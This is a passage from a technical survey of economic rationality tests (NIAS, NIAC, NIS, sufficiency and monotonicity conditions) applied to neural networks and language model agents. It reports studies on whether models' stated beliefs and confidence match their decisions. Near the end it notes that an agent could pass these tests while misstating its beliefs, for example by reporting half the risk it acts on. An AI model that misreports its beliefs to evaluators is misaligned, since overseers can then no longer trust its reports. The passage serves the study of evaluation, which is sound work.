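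The rule "second time, do the other thing" keeps the first action and makes the second its opposite. This rule is adapted, and it turns Left-Left into Left-Right, which raises the payoff from 0 to 1 without lowering the payoff of any other sequence. Left-Left is therefore truly dominated, and the tester concludes that the agent is irrational. The tester has about a 94% chance of seeing Left-Left at least once in ten runs.

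The verdict is wrong because the agent would have to know that this is its second choice to follow the rule, and it doesn't. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that a player who knows how many actions have been played can't be absentminded.

Such errors can also arise without absentmindedness. The forgetful agent in the corridor does best by taking the side room, worth 0.9, when the sign points left and opening the right-hand door otherwise, but entering the side room is truly dominated. Under the dominating rule, the agent walks on instead, then opens the left-hand door with probability 0.95 and the right-hand door otherwise. This earns 0.95 instead of 0.9 if the reward is on the left, and 0.05 instead of 0 if it is on the right. A tester who saw the agent enter the side room once would therefore reject an optimal policy. The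 agent can't follow the dominating rule, because at the doors it no longer remembers that it had meant to enter the side room.

Forgetting can also cause errors in Deb and Renou's test. Suppose two agents see the same seven readings of a fixed state, $x, x, y, y, y, y, x$, each right 80% of the time. Both agents want to match the state, but one remembers every reading and the other remembers only the latest. After the third reading, the first gives $x$ a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. After the seventh, these probabilities are reversed. The agents have swapped choices, so they fail the test, although each has chosen as well as its memory allows.

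### Deviations that a forgetful agent can carry out

A tester can avoid these errors by considering only deviations that the agent could carry out. If the tester knows the agent's information sets, the replacement action at each decision point should depend only on the current information set and the action the agent was about to take. An absentminded agent must also use the same replacement rule every time it visits an information set.

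The Left/Right agent passes this restricted test. No matter how it replaces Left and Right, its two actions remain independent and have the same probabilities, so it can't earn more than 1/2. The corridor agent passes too, because once it has walked past the side room, it must treat the doors the same way whichever way the sign pointed.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of forgetting, which affect the available deviations differently.

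| What the agent forgets | Deviations it can't carry out |
|---|---|
| Only its own past actions | None, if its policy doesn't randomise, because it can work out what it did from the signals it remembers |
| Past signals | Those that use an earlier intention as a reminder of a lost signal, such as the rule for the side room |
| Whether it has been at this decision point before | Those that treat the first and second visits differently, such as "second time, do the other thing" |

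Even an agent that remembers nothing can use some deviations. For example, the CEO can follow "never invest", and the firm can toss a coin whenever it is about to wait. The limits of 2/3 and 4/5 therefore hold for forgetful agents too. A tester who doesn't know what an agent remembers can still reject its behaviour by finding a dominating rule that needs no memory.

Neither de Oliveira and Lamba nor Makris and Renou restrict deviations in this way. Tewolde and colleagues study equilibrium tests that do, but the tester must know the policy and the information sets.

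If a deviation rule that the agent can carry out raises its expected utility, its policy is not ex ante optimal. The proof of the converse doesn't carry over to restricted rules, because it requires the expected gain to be linear in the deviation rule. When the agent has to replace each action separately, the gain depends on the product of the replacement probabilities, so it isn't linear.

For the same reason, the tester can no longer find the best rule by linear programming. The search becomes an optimisation problem under imperfect recall, which is NP-hard in general. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) shows how to convert some of these problems, if they don't involve absentmindedness, into equivalent, easier ones in which the player forgets only past actions.

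Agents may also forget by choice. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies games in which computation lowers a player's utility, so players may rationally decide to forget. A payoff $u(a, \omega)$ that depends only on actions and states leaves out this loss, so an agent that discards information to save memory could fail the test even though its decision to forget was rational.

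### What a learned agent would have to supply

De Oliveira and Lamba illustrate their theorems with worked examples from economics and report no run on a learned agent. To apply their test to one, a tester would need:

- a short list of possible actions at each step, and a payoff for every sequence of them in every state. A simulated task provides both. A language model agent acts by writing text, so the tester would first have to sort its outputs into a few categories, such as "invest" and "pull back";
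- a record of the agent's actions, and for the second theorem also the hidden state on each run;
- for the population theorems, many independent runs, with a newly drawn state each time. A thousand copies of one model that read the same news don't count as a thousand independent agents;
- knowledge of whether the agent's actions affect what it observes, since Makris and Renou's version is the right one if they do;
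- enough knowledge of the agent's memory to tell whether it could follow the dominating rule.

Developers usually have their agents' observations as well, so they can check each decision against what the agent knew. The test is more useful to an outsider, such as an auditor who can see the agent's actions but not the confidential documents it has read.

Deb and Renou's test needs less, and its main assumption is easier to satisfy with language models than with people, because a tester can give two models identical inputs. The test still works if the models have different priors, as long as the state is fixed and they interpret the evidence in the same way, because a difference in priors then has the same effect as a difference in thresholds.

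Trained networks often choose actions at random, with probabilities that never reach zero. Given enough runs, such a network will play any truly dominated sequence, so it would fail the first theorem's test however rare its mistakes were. The size of the loss is more informative. In the firm's problem with $\delta = 0.7$, waiting earns at most 3.5, while an immediate coin toss earns 4 on average. A network that waits in 1% of its runs therefore loses at least 0.005 per run on average.

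## What do choices across tasks reveal about limited information?

A tester who can't see an agent's observations can still measure how its choices depend on the true state. Suppose the agent makes one choice per run, and the tester knows the true state each time. After many runs, the tester can estimate the probability of each action in each state. Economists call this *state-dependent stochastic choice data*. If an agent opens the left door in 80% of the runs where the prize is on the left and in 20% of the runs where it isn't, the agent must have had some information about the prize's location.

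One such record is enough for a test like those for sequences of actions. Several records reveal more if they come from tasks that differ only in their payoffs, because an agent that can decide what to learn should learn more when more is at stake. This is the central idea of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. Sims assumed that people can process only part of the available information, and measured how much they process in bits. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test that works for any cost of information, whether or not it depends on the number of bits processed.

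### Switching actions

Let $P_i(a, \omega)$ be the probability that the state in task $i$ is $\omega$ and the agent picks $a$, and let $u_i(a, \omega)$ be the payoff. The first condition is *no improving action switches*, or NIAS. For every task $i$ and all actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{\omega} P_i(a, \omega)\,u_i(a, \omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} P_i(a, \omega)\,u_i(b, \omega).$$

In other words, the agent must not be able to gain by picking $b$ every time it would have picked $a$.

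Suppose two states are equally likely. A yields 1 in the first state, B yields 4 in the second, and the wrong choice yields nothing. An agent picks A in 70% of runs in the first state and 30% of runs in the second. When it picks A, the probability of the first state is 0.7, so A yields 0.7 on average while B would yield 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the agent's choices fail NIAS. Always picking B would raise its average payoff from 1.75 to 2, so its regret is at least 0.25. The same choices would pass NIAS if B yielded only 2 in the second state.

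NIAS holds exactly when the choices could come from an agent that receives some private signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. It is the one-action version of de Oliveira and Lamba's test for a population with known states, so the same argument applies.

### Swapping attention

NIAS takes the agent's information as given. To test whether the agent chose its information well, the tester compares tasks. Let

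$$G_{ij} = \sum_{a} \max_{b} \sum_{\omega} P_j(a, \omega)\,u_i(b, \omega)$$

be the most the agent could earn in task $i$ with the information that its choices in task $j$ reveal. The second condition, *no improving attention cycles*, or NIAC, requires that for every cycle of tasks $i_1, \dots, i_n$, with $i_{n+1} = i_1$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_{i_k i_k} \;\geq\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} G_{i_k i_{k+1}}.$$

Suppose an agent has to name one of two equally likely states and earns the stake if it is right. It is right 90% of the time at stake 1 and 60% of the time at stake 2, so its expected total is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. If it swapped its attention between the two tasks, it would expect 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, so NIAC fails. Measured by mutual information, as in Sims's work, the agent acquired about 0.53 bits at stake 1 and 0.03 bits at stake 2.

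No cost of information can make this behavior rational. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the costs of what the agent learned in the two tasks. Its attention at stake 1 is worth the cost only if $K_1 - K_2 \leq 0.3$, and its attention at stake 2 only if $K_1 - K_2 \geq 0.6$. Adding such inequalities around a cycle cancels the costs, so they don't appear in the NIAC formula.

If the agent is instead right 60% of the time at stake 1 and 90% at stake 2, it passes, and the tester can infer that the better information costs between 0.3 and 0.6 more than the worse.

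An agent may know more than its choices reveal. If it is nearly certain on some runs and barely confident on others but picks the same action on both, the tester sees only the average. Caplin and Dean show that a failure of NIAC still counts against such an agent, because the revealed information is worth exactly what the agent earned in its own task, and any hidden detail could only make the swap more profitable in other tasks. They also prove that whenever data pass both NIAS and NIAC, some cost of information explains them. Requiring that better information cost more, or that learning nothing be free, doesn't exclude any further data.

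The test requires payoffs to be in the same units across tasks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) relate NIAC to the General Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to check whether a consumer's purchases maximise some utility function. Their more general version of the test lets the weight of payoffs relative to information costs vary between tasks. The agent that was right 90% and 60% of the time passes this version if a unit of payoff counts at least twice as much in the first task as in the second. A tester who doesn't know how the agent compares payoffs across tasks can therefore use only this weaker version.

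### Fixed capacity

Some agents can't buy better information at any price. They can only choose how to use a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original model. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, show that choices are consistent with such a limit exactly when they satisfy *no improving switches*, or NIS. For all tasks $i$ and $j$,

$$\sum_{a, \omega} P_i(a, \omega)\,u_i(a, \omega) \;\geq\; G_{ij}.$$

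When $i = j$, this condition is the same as NIAS. When the tasks differ, it requires that the agent could not have earned more in one task with the information it used in another. The agent that was right 60% of the time at stake 1 and 90% at stake 2 fails, because with its stake 2 information it would have earned 0.9 instead of 0.6 at stake 1.

| Condition | The agent can't gain by | Model of the agent |
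|---|---|---|
| NIAS | replacing one action with another throughout a task | It acts optimally on some private information |
| NIAS and NIAC | also rotating its information among tasks | It also chooses its information, at a cost |
| NIS | using any task's information in any other task | It chooses its information from a fixed set, at no cost |

People often fail NIS. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh that Caplin and colleagues reanalysed, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and said whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Accuracy was 67% at the lowest reward and 75% at the highest. The participants passed NIAS and NIAC but failed NIS, since they could evidently have done better at the low rewards. In another experiment, on judging the size of an angle, Caplin and colleagues found no strong evidence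 against NIS. They suggest that extra effort may not help much in such tasks.

NIS is a natural standard for a trained network with frozen weights if the network processes its observations the same way whatever the stakes. A language model that reasons longer when more is at stake may fail NIS and still be rational.

### Where forgetting goes

When each run records only one choice, a tester can't tell whether the agent forgot something or never saw it, just as the two uninformed agents at the corridor's junction looked alike. The tests treat what the agent remembers when it chooses as its information, and count any effort spent on remembering as part of the cost.

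Tests that compare choices across tasks are fairer to forgetful agents than tests for sequences of actions, which can reject an optimal policy because of a deviation the agent couldn't carry out. In the tests across tasks, the deviations are to relabel the final action or to use in one task the policy from another, and even an absentminded agent can do both. So an agent with the best policy its memory allows will pass, provided that its memory is equally good in all the tasks.

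The tasks should differ only in payoffs, and ideally the agent should not know the payoffs until the run begins. If the stake-1 corridor has ten cells and the stake-2 corridor has forty, an agent whose memory fades may be right 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second, even if it makes the best possible use of what it remembers.

An agent can also pass all three tests while ignoring useful information. If the prize is equally likely to be behind either door and worth the same behind both, an agent that always opens the left door passes, even when a reliable and free sign shows where the prize is. So passing these tests, like passing the ones for sequences of actions, puts no upper limit on regret. Failing NIAS or NIAC does establish a minimum loss, such as the 0.3 that the agent with misplaced attention lost over its two tasks.

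### Image classifiers

In an early application to neural networks, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) tested 200 networks of five designs that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The true class was the state and the predicted class was the action. The paper compared groups of 20 networks trained for 10 to 200 passes through the data. Within a group, each network counted as an agent with its own utility function, and all shared one cost of information.

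Every group passed NIAS and NIAC. The margins were larger for the three newer designs than for LeNet and AlexNet. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also used the fitted utilities and costs to predict how accurate the networks would be after training on images with a new amount of added noise. The largest prediction error for any class was 5.9 percentage points.

The predictions show that the model summarises the networks' behaviour well, but passing the test is weak evidence of rationality because the networks' utilities were unknown. The tester could choose 100 utilities and a cost for each network, which gave 2,020 adjustable numbers per group to fit 1,800 independent choice frequencies. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that setting every utility to zero passes the test trivially, as a zero reward does in inverse reinforcement learning. When they required all the networks in a group to share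 one utility function, the groups still passed, but by an average margin about 20 times smaller.

### A network with a known objective

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by treating the negative of a network's training loss as its utility. They retrained CheXNeXt, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, on 112,120 images, about 1.3% of which were labelled as showing pneumonia. The loss weighted errors on images with pneumonia by $\beta$ and errors on the rest by $1 - \beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the predictions of many training runs at each value.

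The network's action is a confidence score between 0 and 1. If it assigns probability $\gamma$ to pneumonia, the score that minimises its expected loss is

$$a = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1 - \beta - \gamma + 2\beta\gamma}.$$

At a weight of 0.99, an image with the average risk of 1.3% should therefore get a score of about 0.56. NIAS requires this score, although a doctor who read it as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. When Caplin and colleagues sorted the images by score into ten equal groups, the scores were close to the formula's values at all three weights.

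They then calculated the average loss that each set of predictions would produce under each objective, after converting the scores to suit that objective.

| Objective | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Training at a weight of 0.7 gave the lowest loss under every objective, so training at 0.7 and converting the scores gave a lower loss at 0.99 than training at 0.99 did. This violates NIS. The violation is statistically significant (p = 0.001) but amounts to less than 0.4% of the loss.

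Caplin and colleagues conclude that the network learns as if information were costly, because its choices satisfy NIAC, though by a very small margin. If the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 swapped predictions, the gain under one objective would be about 99% of the loss under the other. NIAC held in only 53% of random resamples of the data. Caplin and colleagues reply that the test was strict enough that the choices could have failed it, since any other assignment of the three sets of predictions to the three objectives would have violated NIAC.

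The cost in this model is whatever makes the behaviour optimal, and it need not correspond to computing time or any other resource. If training gets stuck more often at high weights, the tester will record that as a cost too. The training procedure chooses the information here, since a finished network no longer chooses what to learn. The NIS result is therefore evidence about how to train such networks, and only NIAS tests how a finished network uses what it has learned.

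### Language model agents

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) apply the same conditions to language models that infer a hidden state from text, such as whether a user spreads hate speech or a product is good. They report that individual agents satisfy the conditions for rational inattention.

The first of two kinds of agent uses the language model only as a sensor. The model answers a few yes-or-no questions about a text, so four questions reduce a long conversation to one of 16 signals. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If the program has the right probabilities for the signals, the agent should satisfy no improving action switches (NIAS) by construction, so the test mainly checks those probabilities.

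The second kind is an off-the-shelf model that chooses for itself. This case is more informative, but Jain and Krishnamurthy infer the utility function from the model's choices. This makes the test easier to pass, as it did for the image classifiers. A developer who assigns the task could instead fix the payoffs in advance and test whether the model acts on them.

They also study agents that act one after another and see what their predecessors chose. Such agents eventually *herd*, all repeating the same action regardless of what they read. A herding agent appears in the data to ignore its text, but it may still be rational, because the earlier choices can be stronger evidence than one more document.

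### Agents that decide when to stop looking

Many agents gather evidence step by step and decide when they have enough. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy extended the tests to such stopping problems in their work on inverse reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either takes another observation, which carries a penalty, or stops and makes a final choice. The tester watches the agent in at least two environments, where observations have the same reliability and penalty but mistakes have different penalties. The tester knows the prior and the true state on each run and records the final choices, but doesn't know the observations, their reliability or the penalties for mistakes.

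The extension works because everything the agent has seen by the time it stops can be treated as a single signal, and the total cost it has incurred as the cost of that signal. The tester can therefore search for costs of mistakes that satisfy NIAS and NIAC. If such costs exist, the behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping, meaning that in every environment the agent's strategy does at least as well as the strategies it used in the other environments would have done there.

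The test becomes stricter if the tester also records how many observations the agent makes. This is possible in *sequential hypothesis testing*, where every observation costs the same, which one can set to 1. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the prior probability of state $x$, $p_m(a \mid x)$ the probability that the agent ends with choice $a$ in environment $m$ when the state is $x$, $s_m(x, a)$ the cost of that choice, and $C_m$ the average number of observations. Besides NIAS, the data must satisfy

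$$\sum_{x,a} \pi_0(x)\,p_m(a \mid x)\,s_m(x,a) + C_m \;\leq\; \sum_{x,a} \pi_0(x)\,p_n(a \mid x)\,s_m(x,a) + C_n$$

for all environments $m$ and $n$. These inequalities are linear in the unknown costs, so a tester can solve them with standard software. The proof assumes that the agent stops once its belief crosses an upper or lower threshold.

For example, suppose each observation is a sign that is right 80% of the time, and the two states are equally likely. In the first environment, the agent reads one sign and follows it, so it errs 20% of the time. In the second, it reads until one state has two more signs in its favour than the other, which takes 2.94 signs on average and errs 5.9% of the time. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the second rule is at least as good as stopping after one sign only if the penalty for a mistake is at least 13.75 times the penalty for reading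 a sign. The agent's behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping if this ratio is at most 13.75 in the first environment and at least 13.75 in the second.

An agent can pass the test without using the best strategy. Suppose the actual loss from a mistake is 10 in the first environment and 100 in the second. In the second, the agent's strategy has an average loss of 0.059 × 100 + 2.94, or about 8.8, far less than the 21 from reading only one sign. But reading until the lead is three would reduce the loss to about 6.4. The test can't detect this improvement because the agent never used that strategy in either environment.

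In another version, an agent searches several locations for a hidden object and stops when it finds the object. Its actions determine what it observes, which the basic tests don't allow. The tester needs only the average number of times the agent searches each location, given each true position of the object. The agent fails if no search costs would give its search pattern in each environment a lower cost than its patterns from the other environments.

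Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried these methods on simulated agents that were optimal by design. With three environments and 100,000 runs in each, the true costs of mistakes satisfied the inequalities, as did a range of other costs. With 100 environments, four states and 10 million runs in each environment, a method that picks a single estimate recovered the costs with an error of about 4%. These experiments show that the method can recover an optimal agent's costs, but not how learned agents behave.

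The model assumes that the agent applies Bayes' rule to its full history. A forgetful agent can still pass the test, so passing doesn't show that the agent remembered everything it read.

### How many runs are enough

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also bound the probability that chance has produced the wrong verdict, by measuring how far the data are from the opposite one. If the data fail, let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in the choice frequencies, as a sum of squares, that would make them pass. With two states, two environments and $K$ runs for each combination of the two, and even prior odds that the agent is optimal, the probability that it is optimal although its data fail is at most

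$$8\,e^{-\varepsilon K/4}.$$

If the data pass, the same formula bounds the probability that the agent isn't optimal, where $\varepsilon$ is now the smallest change that would make them fail.

The same reasoning applies when the payoffs are known. The agent that was right 90% of the time at stake 1 and 60% at stake 2 would pass NIAC if both figures were 75%, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.18$. With 100 runs for each state and stake, the bound is about 9%, and with 150 it falls below 1%. If the agent's accuracy were 76.5% and 73.5%, the tester would need about 15,000 runs per combination to reach the same confidence. So a near-tie like the one between the X-ray networks may remain unresolved even with a lot of data.

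The bounds assume that runs are independent, which isn't true if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next or learns during the test.

### Tests with nothing to find out

Researchers also test whether language models have consistent preferences when the prompt contains all the relevant information. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments. The prompt stated each investment's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The model had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B".

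A language model gives every possible token $i$ a score $u_i$, called a logit, and picks that token with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Economists use the same formula to model people who maximise a utility with random noise. Buchanan and Foster can therefore read the utilities of open-weight models directly from the logits, but they estimate those of closed models from repeated choices.

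The models did very well on three requirements. They preferred a higher return for the same risk (monotonicity), they responded smoothly to small changes (continuity), and a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C (transitivity). They did worse when irrelevant details changed. Moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. All twelve models were risk-averse to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels.

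These tests measure a model's preferences when it has nothing to discover or remember. A model could pass all of them and still fail NIAS, for example by misjudging how well a company's report predicts its future profits. The single-token answer also prevents the model from reasoning before it chooses. To test perception and memory as well, a tester could put the figures in long documents, remove the documents before the model chooses, and record its choices for each true return at several levels of stakes. The tester would also have to shuffle the order of the options, because a habit of picking the first one could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of information.

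## Do an agent's stated beliefs explain its actions?

A language model can state its beliefs as well as act on them. A tester can show it a patient's record and ask for both the probability of heart disease and a diagnosis. If the model bases its diagnosis on that probability, the tester learns much of what the model knew. But the model may produce the two answers independently, in which case the stated probability doesn't explain the diagnosis.

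In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test of whether an agent's stated beliefs explain its actions. They ask for the belief and the action in separate context windows, so that neither answer can influence the other. They then check whether an approximately rational agent with the stated belief could have acted the same way. The tester needs to know the true outcome in each case but not the agent's utility function.

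### Two conditions

Let $\theta$ be the unknown state, such as whether the patient is ill, and $x$ the agent's observation. If the agent has belief $b$, action $a$ has expected utility $v_a(b) = \sum_\theta b_\theta\, u(a, \theta)$. A *perturbed utility maximiser* chooses the action probabilities $q$ that maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\, v_a(b) - C(q),$$

where $C$ is a strictly convex function. This term allows the agent to depart from the best action. If $C$ is negative entropy, the agent is Boltzmann-rational. If $C$ measures the distance from a default policy, the agent trades utility against keeping to its habits, much as in the objective that developers often use to fine-tune language models.

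In this model, the observation affects the action only through the belief. With a given belief, the agent uses the same action probabilities whether or not the patient is ill. So once the tester knows the belief, the action should carry no further information about the truth, which is called the sufficiency condition. Suppose an agent in the corridor says that the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, but opens the door indicated by a sign that is right 80% of the time. It finds the prize in 80% of runs, so its choices carry information that its stated belief leaves out.

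The second condition concerns how actions change with belief. Suppose the agent uses action probabilities $q$ at belief $b$ and $q'$ at belief $b'$. Each must be at least as good as the other at its own belief:

$$q \cdot v(b) - C(q) \geq q' \cdot v(b) - C(q'), \qquad q' \cdot v(b') - C(q') \geq q \cdot v(b') - C(q).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $C$ and leaves

$$(q' - q) \cdot (v(b') - v(b)) \geq 0.$$

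When the belief changes, the agent must on balance shift towards actions whose expected utility has risen. Adding such inequalities around any cycle of beliefs gives the full condition, called *cyclic monotonicity*. The test for improving attention cycles uses the same kind of sum to cancel information costs.

With two states, the condition is simpler. Let $p$ be the stated probability of illness and $d_a$ the utility of action $a$ if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The sum $\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$ must never fall as $p$ rises. The tester doesn't know the $d_a$, but can use linear programming to search for values, not all equal, that meet this condition. If no such values exist, the data fail the test.

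Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient when the only requirement on $C$ is that it is convex. Whenever both conditions hold, some agent with the stated beliefs would produce the same joint distribution of beliefs, actions and outcomes. A test that uses only these data and assumes no particular utility function therefore cannot reject more agents without rejecting some that fit the model.

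The utility $u(a, \theta)$ must not depend on the observation $x$. Otherwise any behaviour would pass, as it does when a reward may depend on the whole history. But this restriction can lead the tester to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model underestimates the risk for old patients and also, out of caution, declines to diagnose them more often. Among patients with the same stated risk, those it declines to diagnose are more often ill. The tester would conclude that the model's decisions used information about illness that its stated risks left out, when the model may only have been more cautious with old patients. Yamin and colleagues accept this because they see no observable difference between the two explanations.

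### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the others used probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each model received 200 cases per task, each case five times, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the violations, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table's first column shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error. The second shows the margin by which the monotonicity condition held, which can range from −1 to 1. The third shows how much stated probabilities moved when the prompt mentioned a scoring rule that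 rewards honest reports. For comparison, repeating the original prompt produced variation of about 0.1.

| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Monotonicity margin | Change under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.218 |

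Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but the discrepancies were larger for heart disease, where adding the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Monotonicity held more consistently. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it, although the data for six other combinations of model and task were consistent with a margin of zero.

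Beliefs can guide actions without being coherent with each other. A model's stated probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities it would state after learning the answer to one more question, weighted by the probability it gives each answer. The models often violated this rule, including some that did well on the tests of actions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports similar incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. On 48 of 100 stock-days, a bookmaker could have exploited the forecasts for a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake.

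### One belief behind sixteen answers

A stated probability may be only a noisy measurement of a belief, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred the belief from many answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions per case. In three it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating, and in the other thirteen it made a yes-or-no decision.

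Their statistical model gives each case a single latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The probability of answering "yes" to decision $j$ is

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln(z/(1-z))$. The stated probability has mean $z$. The model assumes that all 16 answers are independent given $z$ and that "yes" becomes more likely as $z$ rises. A language model whose answers don't fit this pattern will be hard to predict.

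Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variance. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second latent variable or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference. For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

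Twelve of the decisions tested whether the models followed instructions about risk. The prompt gave a probability threshold for acting, how much worse one kind of error was than the other, or the payoffs of a bet. For example, "act if the probability is at least 20%", "a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm" and "win 4 points or lose 1" all imply the same threshold for an agent that maximises its expected score. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Weaker models used different thresholds in different framings, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet. Their answers still varied systematically with the latent belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into numbers or decisions.

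A model's belief can also change while it reasons. For 30 cases per domain, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case in five separate rounds, then sampled five stated probabilities after each round. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which round of reasoning came before them. Answers from one round helped predict answers from another, but generally not as well as answers from the same round did.

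A model that reasons afresh in each context may act on a different belief from the one it stated, which can affect the result of Yamin and colleagues' test. Suppose half the patients have an 80% risk of illness and half a 20% risk. The model states each patient's risk in one context and gives a diagnosis in another, and each time it reasons it puts one patient in ten in the wrong group. It always states the risk of the group it has chosen, and it diagnoses patients as ill if it has put them in the high-risk group and healthy otherwise. Among patients whose stated risk is 80%, 79% of those diagnosed as ill really are ill, compared with 50% of those diagnosed as healthy. The model fails the sufficiency test even though it acts on its current belief every time. Asking for the belief and the action after the same reasoning, in separate copies of the conversation, would avoid the problem.

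### Decisions about one's own ability

Models can also state how likely they are to succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and it could solve about half of the tasks.

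Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, $w$. In each group, they found the stated chance $p$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions. They then inferred each model's utility function $u$ by assuming that it is indifferent at the threshold:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

If the threshold at zero profit is 0.6, for example, losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse.

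Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated chances. The thresholds are reasonable evidence for this, but the model gave both answers in one reply, with the stated chance first, so its decision could simply follow from the number it had just written. They also note that every inferred utility function rises with profit, as rationality requires. However, the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

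$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,[u(w) - u(w-1)],$$

so every step has the same sign, and they set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$. Any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 would have produced a rising function.

All the models overestimated their chances, so rational decisions didn't ensure good results. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident after repeated failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained overconfident, but it learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose.

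In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much worse fit between confidence and decisions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% when $\lambda = 10$ and 99% when $\lambda = 100$. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, their decisions at penalties of 10 or more matched this rule only 12–62% of the time, depending on the model. If GPT-5-mini had applied the rule to its stated confidence, its average score, divided by the penalty, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09.

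A model that always answers can still satisfy the weak form of Yamin and colleagues' two conditions. Its action carries no information, and its action probabilities never change, so they never move in the wrong direction. A tester can detect the mistake only by setting the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder did this, and GPT-5.6 Terra responded well. That model is newer than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, and it judged patients, games and experiments instead of its own answers, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference matters.

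### What a pass leaves open

An agent can pass the test with highly inaccurate beliefs, as long as it acts on them. It can also pass while misstating its beliefs. With two states, both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities rank the cases, so an agent that always reported half the risk it acted on would get the same result as an honest one. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deceive the tester.

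Passing also doesn't show that the agent uses its beliefs well. The earlier agent, which sees three signs that are each right 80% of the time, could correctly state the probability that follows from all three and still obey the first.

| Signs pointing left | Stated probability of left | Share of runs in which it opens the left door |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
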